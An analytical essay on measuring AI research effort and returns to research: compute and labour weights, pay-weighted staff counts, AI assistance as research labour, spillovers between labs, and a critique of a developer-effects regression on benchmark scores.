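Spending shares from the start of the period give coding inference almost no weight, while shares from the end give it a weight of 6.8 percent for the whole period. Economists often average the two, which works well when shares change slowly. Here the average is too high because coding inference grows exponentially, so its share stays small for most of the period and does not reach half its final level until the sixth month.

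Updating the weights continuously avoids the problem. With constant prices, the result equals the growth of total spending, here 1.73-fold. A company could approximate this by calculating effort growth each month and multiplying the monthly growth factors.

The 1.73-fold figure probably still leaves out how much more useful AI models became for research. Under constant returns, the cheapest mix of inputs depends only on their relative prices, so constant prices give a company no reason to shift its spending so sharply. It would have a reason if better models made each unit of compute more helpful. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues replace K with K × C^γ, where C is the exponential of the capability index. They cite a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3, implied by a 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference, but warn that this estimate is dated and combines results from different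 tasks.

One more index point then raises research effort by γ × S_K. With the illustrative final share of 6.8 percent, the increase is only 1 to 2 percent. Even with the higher γ, AI assistants would have to account for half of all research spending for the increase to reach 15 percent.

### The return to research and research productivity

Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) for evidence on agriculture and semiconductors. That evidence is about research productivity, the growth rate of efficiency divided by research effort (gA/R). If efficiency grows at a steady rate while effort triples every year, research productivity falls by two thirds a year, but the return to research stays the same.

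A simple model explains how a steady return can coexist with falling productivity:

gA = constant × R^λ × A^(−θ)

The exponent λ measures how much faster discoveries arrive when effort rises, and θ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth rate of gA = λ × gR − θ × gA

On a balanced growth path, gA stays constant, so the left side is zero and

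gA / gR = λ / θ

The observed ratio then equals a stable property of the research process. More effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of further improvements.

If effort suddenly grows faster, the two sides of the last equation differ until efficiency growth catches up. Suppose λ and θ are both 0.3, so the true return is 1, and gA and gR both start at 1.1. If gR then doubles to 2.2, the measured ratio gA/gR is 0.58 in the first year, 0.73 in the second and 0.84 in the third. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the return to research had fallen. If effort growth slowed instead, the ratio would be too high.

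Cunningham and colleagues defend the balanced-growth assumption by citing the smooth historical rate of algorithmic progress, but they don't expect the assumption to hold if AI speeds up research. It may already have failed at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth of training compute was not the cause. If the index measures capability correctly and k has not changed, gA must have risen. Some uncertainty remains because members of METR's team disagreed and redactions limited what METR could publish, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

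Both growth rates should therefore cover the same period, allowing for the delay between research and results. Denain and Wu, for example, matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later. Combining an efficiency estimate from 2024 with the growth of research inputs in 2026 would give a return that applies to neither period.

### Other ways to estimate the weights

Researchers can also estimate the production function from data. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson did this for two areas of computer vision in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2024), and found that deep-learning research depends more on capital, including computing equipment, than traditional research does. This supports giving compute a large weight, but the study did not cover frontier language models.

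Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and cognitive labour. The ratio of the two elasticities then changes with the ratio of the inputs:

compute's elasticity / labour's elasticity = constant × (E / L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is 1, the weights never change. Suppose compute starts with a weight of two thirds and compute per researcher doubles, which takes two and a half years at the growth rates above. Compute's weight then falls to 50 percent if σ is 0.5, because labour becomes the bottleneck, and rises to 74 percent if σ is 2.

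To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how companies' use of compute and labour responds to relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One problem is the quality of the data. Another is that it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. If they do, a company whose experimental compute grows as fast as its training compute may be unable to increase the number of useful experiments it runs. The estimates also face the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified, because a change in research methods can look like substitution.

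For tasks within a researcher's job, time shares can replace cost shares. An hour of coding and an hour of planning cost the company the same, so the proof above applies without market prices for the two tasks. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa uses the share of time spent on coding as the exponent on the amount of code. If that share is one half, producing 16 times as much code raises a researcher's output fourfold. If the other tasks are instead a strict bottleneck, output can at most double. Kwa presents the assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

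Higher output per researcher then enters R with labour's weight. If that weight is one third, doubling every researcher's output raises research effort by only 26 percent. An analyst has to count AI assistance either as higher output per researcher or as K, because including both would count the same help twice.

Weights could also come from managers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. Suppose a manager answers 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 times as much. Dividing the logarithm of each of the first two answers by ln 2 gives elasticities of 0.26 for researchers and 0.49 for compute, or weights of 35 and 65 percent when scaled to sum to 100 percent. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 1.68, less than the 1.8 for doubling both, so this manager thinks that researchers and compute are each more useful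 when the other is plentiful.

The answers may be unreliable. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of how its staff use AI provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the questions' framing and level of detail, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Managers also have an incentive to exaggerate the value of whichever resource they want more of. A company could test managers' judgement by recording their predictions before it changes a team's budget and comparing them with the results.

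Randomly allocating inputs would provide stronger evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute or, to save money, varying AI labour. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in a newsletter for Epoch AI, also think experiments are the best way to improve on the existing evidence.

The main difficulty is the number of teams required. If log progress has a standard deviation of 0.5 across similar teams and compute's true elasticity is 0.6, giving 20 teams twice the compute of another 20 would produce an elasticity estimate with a 95 percent interval of about 0.15 to 1.05. With 100 teams in each group, the interval would narrow to about 0.4 to 0.8. Teams in the same company also share discoveries, so the difference between the groups is smaller than the full effect of additional compute.

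OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 were not a good substitute for such an experiment. The August restrictions on Astra left the total compute for reinforcement learning almost unchanged. The wider restrictions in July reduced it sharply, but researchers had to rebuild their workflows at the same time, so any effect on progress would reflect lost labour as well as lost compute.

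## Measuring research labour

Human labour makes up about a third of the research effort index. The growth rate used for it so far, about 2.5-fold a year, comes from counts of all employees. A better measure would cover only the people who do research and give more weight to those who contribute more. It also has to account for AI systems that now do part of the research.

### Counting staff

Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of headcount. Epoch AI's data show total staff at frontier labs growing two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, and Whitfill and Wu found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic over 2022–2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite no later figures, although they were writing in September 2026. On a logarithmic scale the range is 0.69 to 1.10, so with a weight of one third on labour, the choice of estimate within it changes the yearly growth of research effort by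 up to 0.14.

The larger problem is that not all employees are researchers. Sales and policy staff do not improve algorithms. Infrastructure staff are harder to classify, because some keep research computers running while others keep the product online. The mix of staff also seems to be changing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a March 2026 study of frontier companies' job postings showed a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, such as sales and marketing.

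Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 to 2,500 employees while its research staff grows from 500 to 800. Headcount rises 2.5-fold and research labour 1.6-fold. If compute grows 3.3-fold and efficiency threefold, the estimated return to research is 1.00 with headcount as the measure of labour and 1.15 with research staff. As with omitted compute, the error arises only because the share of employees who do research changed.

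Job titles are one way to separate researchers from other staff, but OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". Paper authorship is another way to identify researchers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues used it to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, by linking publication records to US Census data on employers and workers. They found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, so a count of authors would tend to miss researchers after they move to industry.

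Contributor lists avoid that problem when a company publishes them. Epoch AI, for example, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But such lists usually leave out people whose projects failed, even though failed experiments are part of research effort. They can also include staff who don't do research. Anthropic's figures on code output treat anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months as an active contributor, which would include salespeople who started coding, as Kwa points out in his July note for METR.

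### Weighting workers by their pay

Even an accurate count of researchers treats a new graduate and the head of a research team as equal. Statistical agencies handle this by dividing workers into groups and weighting each group's growth by its share of the wage bill:

gL = Σ wᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth in hours worked by group i, and wᵢ is the group's share of total pay, usually averaged over the start and end of the period. As with cost shares in general, weighting by pay assumes that relative pay reflects relative contribution.

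The Bureau of Economic Analysis separately reports how much workers with and without a bachelor's degree contribute to US growth. Between 1997 and 2024, workers with a degree contributed 0.59 percentage points a year, while those without one contributed −0.01 because their total hours fell. A count of hours that ignored education would not have shown most of this shift.

Grouping research staff by education would be of little use at an AI lab, where most have degrees. Seniority and type of work would be better groupings, and Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by both. A hypothetical lab has 20 senior researchers paid $3 million each and 80 junior ones paid $500,000 each, so seniors receive 60 percent of the $100 million wage bill. The lab then doubles its headcount to 200 in one of three ways, with pay unchanged.

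| New staff | Seniors and juniors afterwards | Growth of headcount | Growth of quality-adjusted labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 juniors | 20 and 180 | 2.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 20 seniors, 80 juniors | 40 and 160 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 40 seniors, 60 juniors | 60 and 140 | 2.0-fold | 2.5-fold |

In the first row, the number of juniors grows 2.25-fold, or 0.81 on a logarithmic scale. Their share of pay rises from 40 to 60 percent, averaging 50 percent, so quality-adjusted labour grows by 0.41 on the same scale, or 1.5-fold. An analyst who used headcount would overstate the growth of labour and therefore understate research productivity.

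### Dividing spending by a wage index

If a lab publishes its research payroll but no breakdown of staff, an analyst can divide the payroll by a wage index. Bloom and colleagues did this in their study of research productivity, dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. The method gives the same answer as the group formula in the example above, where pay rates don't change and the payroll rises to $150 million, $200 million or $250 million, which is 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 times its starting level.

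The choice of wage index strongly affects measured labour growth when pay at AI labs is rising faster than elsewhere. Suppose a lab's payroll quadruples in a year when graduates across the economy receive a 4 percent raise and pay for equivalent AI researchers doubles. Measured labour grows 3.8-fold if payroll is divided by the economy-wide index, but twofold if it is divided by the AI index. Dividing by the lab's own average pay would remove the quality adjustment, because the result is just the number of employees.

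A wage index for AI researchers has to track the price of the same skills over time, and nobody publishes one. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. This gives some idea of how far such an index could depart from ordinary wages, although part of the increase may reflect skills that publication records do not capture rather than a higher price for the same skills.

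### What very high pay reflects

All these methods assume that someone who earns thirty times as much contributes thirty times as much. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It puts the pay of the best-known researchers at more than $30 million a year, over ten times what most of their colleagues at frontier labs earn. These figures are rough, and the highest come from news reports. In 2025 Meta allegedly offered OpenAI researchers packages worth $100 million, and Epoch AI expects that even $100 million a year may eventually not be enough.

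If these researchers are thirty times as productive, weighting by pay is correct. Epoch AI argues that productivity does not fully explain their pay, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able people cannot replace the best one. A model may serve a billion users, so a slight improvement is worth a lot. Choosing experiments well is also valuable because labs have limited compute to run them.

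Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher can learn something from two of them, and a star from three. If the lab already has one very good researcher, hiring another adds little because both learn the same two things, while hiring the star adds a third. The star is worth far more to the lab than a second very good researcher, despite having only 1.5 times as many insights. But a second star with the same intuition would also add little. Pay can therefore be a fair guide to the value of one hire but overstate the combined contribution of ten such hires. Star pay may also rise because the product has more users, which doesn't increase the amount of research labour.

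High pay can also reflect rare knowledge, such as the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A lab that hires a researcher with this knowledge is partly buying information, which can raise its efficiency quickly but only once. A pay-weighted index would instead record a lasting increase in labour. Research productivity would look high in the year the lab applied the information and low afterwards, although the researcher worked equally well throughout.

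Finally, labs may bid up pay because they are competing for a very large prize. In the staffing example, suppose rival offers force the lab to double its senior researchers' pay to $6 million, and nobody joins or leaves. The payroll rises from $100 million to $160 million. Dividing it by an unchanged economy-wide wage index shows labour growing 1.6-fold, while the group formula correctly shows no growth. Seniors now receive 75 percent of pay, however, so the formula will give more weight to any later senior hire.

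A rough calculation shows how much the explanation matters. A hypothetical lab with 300 researchers earning $1 million each doubles its payroll by hiring ten stars at $30 million each. Labour has a weight of one third in research effort.

| Contribution of a star, relative to other researchers | True growth of labour | Growth weighted by pay | Error in measured research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
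| 30 times | 2.00-fold | 2.00-fold | None |
| Twice | 1.07-fold | 2.00-fold | 19% too low |
| The same | 1.03-fold | 2.00-fold | 20% too low |

The error affects only the research account and leaves the efficiency residual, gA, unchanged.

Studies of people who change employers can help separate individual talent from the contribution of colleagues. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes research on financial analysts, in which top performers who moved with their teammates did about as well as before. In American football, punters, who kick the ball and interact little with teammates, also kept up their performance after moving. AI researchers may depend more on colleagues than punters do. One of a dozen people involved in recruiting them who spoke to Reuters compared the process to chess, with labs paying for "specialised and complementary expertise", according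 to Gulf Times. If a researcher's value depends on who else is on the team, no single weight for that researcher will be accurate at every lab.

Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality, since existing tests use small, isolated tasks. The superstar effect, rare knowledge and bidding all tend to overstate the growth of pay-weighted labour when a lab hires stars or raises their pay. A sensible approach is to calculate the index with full pay and again with the highest packages capped at the pay of an ordinary senior researcher, then report both results.

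### AI systems as research labour

Labs also get research work from AI systems, which are not on the payroll. If agents let the same staff do twice as much, an analyst can count the additional work as labour or leave it out. Counting it raises the measured growth of R, while leaving it out makes human researchers appear more productive, just as unmeasured improvements in machinery once appeared in economists' productivity residuals.

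The table below applies three reports of AI's effect to the year from early 2025 to early 2026. It assumes a labour weight of one third, threefold growth in efficiency, and the earlier growth rates for staff (2.5-fold) and compute (3.3-fold). The gains multiply human labour, so the table does not count the compute that runs the assistants again as a separate input.

| Treatment of AI work | Output per researcher from AI | Growth of research effort, gR | Return to research |
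|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | – | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| METR's survey | 1.3 to 2 times | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Redwood Research author's guess | 1 to 1.55 times | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic staff's report | 1 to 4 times | 1.56 | 0.70 |

The starting value of 1 in the last two rows follows Cunningham and colleagues, who note that estimates from early 2025 did not conclusively show any gain. The return to research is 12 to 30 percent lower when AI work counts as labour, so researchers have to specify whether they count it. The evidence behind the figures is weak.

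### Surveys of technical workers

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how AI had changed the value of their work and, separately, how much faster they completed it. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may matter little to the project.

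For the labour index, value is the better measure. METR came especially close to measuring it by asking how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would have to hire as a replacement. METR also asked how long the same work would have taken without AI. It expected the number of copies to be larger than the time multiple, because splitting work among several people is inefficient, but did not clearly find this. Respondents may not have distinguished the two questions.

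On one survey question, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The same people gave all three figures in one sitting, relying on memory for the first, a current impression for the second and a forecast for the third, so these are not three separate measurements. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR considers significant selection bias plausible. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of its early 2025 experiment, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points.

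METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Experiments could correct such mistakes, but they now have the opposite bias. In one trial, METR paid developers $50 an hour and randomly assigned which of their tasks they could do with AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks for that reason. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks with the largest expected gains, and METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

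### The fourfold gain at Anthropic

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives a much larger figure. Staff reported that AI had made them roughly four times as productive. According to METR, the number comes from a Slack poll of 130 people.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for giving almost no public detail about the survey. Without the wording of the question, "four times as productive" could mean several things:

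- AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, meetings and thinking included;
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with the same skills;
- last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

A labour index counts people, so it needs the second meaning. The first would be worth more, because four people can't divide every task among themselves. The third overstates the gain if some of last week's work was worth doing only because AI reduced the effort it took. The essay calls a fourfold gain in the first sense very unlikely and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55.

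The same system card says that AI falls well short of doubling the overall pace of Anthropic's progress. This is consistent with a large productivity gain for researchers. In the Redwood Research model, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experimental compute 0.45, so quadrupling labour speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14. In the model, about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.75.

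### Estimating the gain from code

Kwa tried to infer the gain from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. His model also lets them divide their time differently once coding becomes faster, in a way that depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

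| σ | Coding speed per hour needed to explain the data | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The estimates are similar whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so the eightfold rise in code output implies a very large coding speed-up, which frees time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same rise. The similarity is partly luck, because σ has little effect on the estimate when code output has grown about 7.4-fold.

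The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before is more doubtful. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (95 percent interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times. Some of the additional code may be barely useful, and someone still has to check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

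Code output is the closest thing to a regular series. Output per person was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. With σ at 1, output per researcher rises from 1.58 to 2.83 times its 2021–2024 level over those last two quarters. That would add 0.19 to the growth of research effort, on top of about 0.55 from staff and compute. But the series would cover code by anyone at the company, and a change in coding habits could affect it as easily as a change in research.

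### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which does not depend on employees' estimates of their own productivity. The index rates the company's AI research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

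These percentages describe how people and AI divide the work, not how much work they do. If supervising a task at AL4 takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, moving 26 percent of work to that level frees 23 percent of staff time, enough to raise output by 31 percent. If supervision takes half the time, output rises by only 15 percent. If nobody would otherwise have done the AI-led tasks, the share could reach 26 percent without freeing any staff time.

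Anthropic also said that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on its most-used internal platform. To use this figure as a headcount of research labour, an analyst would need an earlier figure to calculate growth and some way to convert agents into researchers. Some of the agents' work also has aims other than raising efficiency. In a sample week in July, about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety.

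Anthropic plans to publish its figures regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. METR wants to survey the same participants again, which would let it compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report then. To turn the automation index into an input series, Anthropic would also have to publish the total amount of research work and the human time that each level of automation requires.

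## Accounting for one lab and for the whole industry

An analyst can apply both accounts to a single lab or to the industry frontier, the most capable model from any lab at a given date. The two levels can give different answers because labs learn from one another. A lab's efficiency residual includes ideas from published papers, methods learned from open-weight models (which anyone can download), knowledge that new staff bring from rivals, and gains from training on rivals' outputs. The lab pays little for most of these contributions, so its own research effort does not reflect them.

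Capability also can't be summed across labs the way a country's output is summed across firms, because two labs with equally capable models do not together have a model that is twice as capable. The industry's capability is that of its most capable lab, while its research effort is the sum of all labs' efforts.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leading lab uses 1 unit of research effort a year and a follower uses 0.5, but both improve algorithmic efficiency fourfold a year because the follower copies the leader's methods. Then gA is ln 4, or about 1.39, for both labs.

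| | Research effort, R | Efficiency growth, gA | Research productivity, gA / R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Follower | 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Industry | 1.5 | 1.39 | 0.92 |

The follower looks twice as productive as the leader, although the leader made the discoveries. The industry's productivity is lower than either lab's because the frontier advances only as fast as the leader, while the industry's total effort includes both labs' effort. If another follower joined with 0.5 units of effort, industry productivity would fall to 0.69, even though improvements would be no harder to find.

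The return to research, gA/gR, depends on the growth of effort, not its level. If both labs double their effort every year, the return is 2.0 for each lab and for the industry. If the follower quadruples its effort while the leader doubles it, industry effort grows from 1.5 to 4 units. The return is then 2.0 for the leader, 1.0 for the follower and 1.4 for the industry.

DeepSeek's models show how large the residual can be at a lab behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, the capability index rose from 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 146.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 eleven months later, while training compute grew only 27 percent, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the central slope of 3.9 points per log unit, the rise equals 3.42 log units of effective compute. Training compute supplied 0.24 of these, and the remaining 3.18 amount to a 24-fold efficiency gain. V3.2 reasons at length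 before it answers, an approach that OpenAI had introduced with o1, so the residual combines DeepSeek's own discoveries, a rival's idea and longer outputs.

### Griliches's treatment of spillovers

In economics, spillovers are the benefits a firm gets from other firms' research without paying their full value. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, discussed how to model spillovers and suggested measuring them through the technological distance between firms. The idea is that a firm learns more from research on problems close to its own.

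Only some benefits from outside research are knowledge spillovers. *R&D and Productivity Growth at Industry Level* distinguishes the industry that does the research from the industry that uses the resulting product, and treats the exchange of ideas between research programmes separately. In AI, a chip designer's research benefits labs mainly through the chips they buy, which add to training compute, T. A training method that a lab learns from a paper raises its algorithmic efficiency, A.

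A simple AI version of Griliches's approach could define the research that lab i can use as

usable research = Rᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

Rᵢ is lab i's own effort, and Rⱼ is the effort of each other lab j. The weight wᵢⱼ is the fraction of lab j's research that lab i can use, and it falls as the technological distance between the two labs grows.

Suppose efficiency growth is proportional to usable research. In the example above, both labs grow at the same rate, so they must have the same amount:

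0.5 + w(follower) × 1 = 1 + w(leader) × 0.5

If the leader learns nothing from the follower, the follower uses half of the leader's research and each lab has 1 usable unit. If each lab instead uses everything the other discovers, both have 1.5 units and the equation also holds. The growth rates in the example fit both cases. But if the follower closed, the leader's efficiency growth would stay the same in the first case and fall by a third in the second.

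To estimate the weights, an analyst would need several kinds of data:

- each lab's research effort in each year, measured in the same way;
- the dates when labs first used particular techniques and when other labs adopted them;
- the movement of researchers between labs;
- the amount of training data that each lab took from rivals' models.

Labs publish very little of the data needed to measure how much they copy from each other. Even complete data might not be enough, because labs can improve at the same time for other reasons, such as buying the same new chips. Griliches (1991), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, reviewed the evidence from other industries, with special attention to the econometric difficulties. For AI, the most useful evidence would come from events that suddenly changed access to one lab's ideas, such as the unexpected publication of a training method.

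### Separating shared progress from developers' advantages

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did not trace ideas between labs. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* they separated progress common to all developers from the advantages of particular ones. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this equation:

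ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + b × log₁₀(T) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of the score p. The coefficient b is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much training compute. The period effect is the same for all models released in the same period, of which there are three, so it measures shared progress. Each of the ten main developers has its own effect, which Mertens and colleagues express relative to small developers. The model effect is what remains. An effect of size x is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(x/b).

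They estimated b at 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. The period effect rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods, which equals a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency. The midpoints of those periods are 1.6 years apart, so shared progress was about 3.5-fold a year. That is between the 2.7-fold in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and the capability index's central estimate of 6-fold. Almost all of the gain came between the first and second periods, since the effect was 0.70 in the second and 0.69 in the third.

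The developer effects range from a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft, and Nvidia's is about the same as Microsoft's. A factor of 60.5 means that a small developer would need 60.5 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score. The estimates for some leading labs are very imprecise. OpenAI's factor is about 10, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to more than 500, even if b is exactly right. The results therefore do not establish that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI used compute more efficiently than small developers.

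Models from the same developer also differ widely in compute efficiency. After allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. That gap equals about two years of efficiency growth at the central estimate. A lab-level account can therefore change greatly depending on which models it includes.

Some of this spread probably reflects fine-tuning. Mertens and colleagues found dataset sizes for 211 base models, which appear in 770 entries on the leaderboard they used. They normally gave a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model, so any gain from the additional training looks like higher efficiency.

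### What a developer effect includes

Mertens and colleagues call the developer effects evidence of a "secret sauce", but their definition of the term includes high-quality datasets, teacher models and fine-tuning strategies as well as engineering skill. The regression cannot separate these, so a lab with ordinary researchers could have the same estimated effect as a lab with excellent ones if it bought better data.

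Teacher models can make a developer look especially efficient. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a main developer to reach a score of 15 percent, is a pruned and distilled version of a larger Nvidia model. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron is far too small to include the larger model's training.

Developers may also train for particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

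Errors in the compute estimates also affect the results. The study estimates DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion of them active for each token, a ratio of 18. Mertens and colleagues therefore appear to have used total instead of active parameters. Overstating compute makes a developer look inefficient, which may help explain why DeepSeek has the lowest factor of the ten.

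The regression holds each developer's effect fixed over time, so a change of developer can look like progress. Google's Flan UL2, the first model in the data to reach 15 percent, used 50 times the compute of Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress accounts for about half of this catch-up gain, and Nvidia's larger developer effect accounts for the other half, roughly tenfold. In the regression, neither company improved relative to other developers, but the industry's smallest model at that score became more efficient because the new one came from Nvidia.

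### Why compute explains 32 percent or 80 to 90 percent

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores, model effects for 47 percent, and developer effects and shared progress together for the remaining 21 percent. Among models from the main developers, compute's share rises to 45 percent, because the sample no longer includes the idiosyncrasies of many small developers.

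The figure of 80 to 90 percent applies to the highest-scoring models. Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the first score and 88 percent of the second. Two labs that train models with the same compute can still get different scores for other reasons, even though compute explains most of both models' lead over a tiny model.

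These are shares of the level of performance, so they depend on the starting point for compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if that starting point is 10^18 FLOP. Starting from 10^21 FLOP would change them to 62 and 84 percent.

Growth accounting instead requires each factor's contribution to the change. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. In Mertens and colleagues' appendix, compute contributes 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the model effect subtracts 1.3. The model effect is negative because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's, so compute contributes more than the entire rise.

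### Checking the compute figures

The appendix lists training compute of 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B and 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, a rise of about 5,000-fold. In Epoch AI's data, the rise is about 470-fold, from 8.1 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. An older, low-precision estimate from Epoch AI for GPT-4.5 was lower still, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The appendix's figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

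The hardware also makes the appendix's figure implausible. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training cost assumed Nvidia H100 chips, which can each perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. The low values, 40,000 chips for 90 days, give 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation. The high values, 100,000 chips for 165 days, give 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation, and only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP even at full utilisation.

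For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on parameter and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The next table shows compute's contribution recalculated for a 500-fold rise. It also shows results using the slope they found for the 61 models from main developers with above-median compute. The percentages are shares of the total rise in log-odds.

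| Gain in log-odds per tenfold compute | 5,000-fold rise | 500-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (all models) | 2.9 (115%) | 2.1 (84%) |
| 0.47 (large models from main developers) | 1.7 (68%) | 1.3 (50%) |

With the main slope, compute still explains most of the improvement after the correction, but no longer all of it. The lower slope would reduce compute's share to half. That slope comes from a small sample, and errors in the compute figures for proprietary models may have flattened it. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope changed over time, as it might if newer methods helped more at large scale. It was 0.13 to 0.16 higher in the later periods, but the standard errors of 0.17 and 0.19 are too large to show a change.

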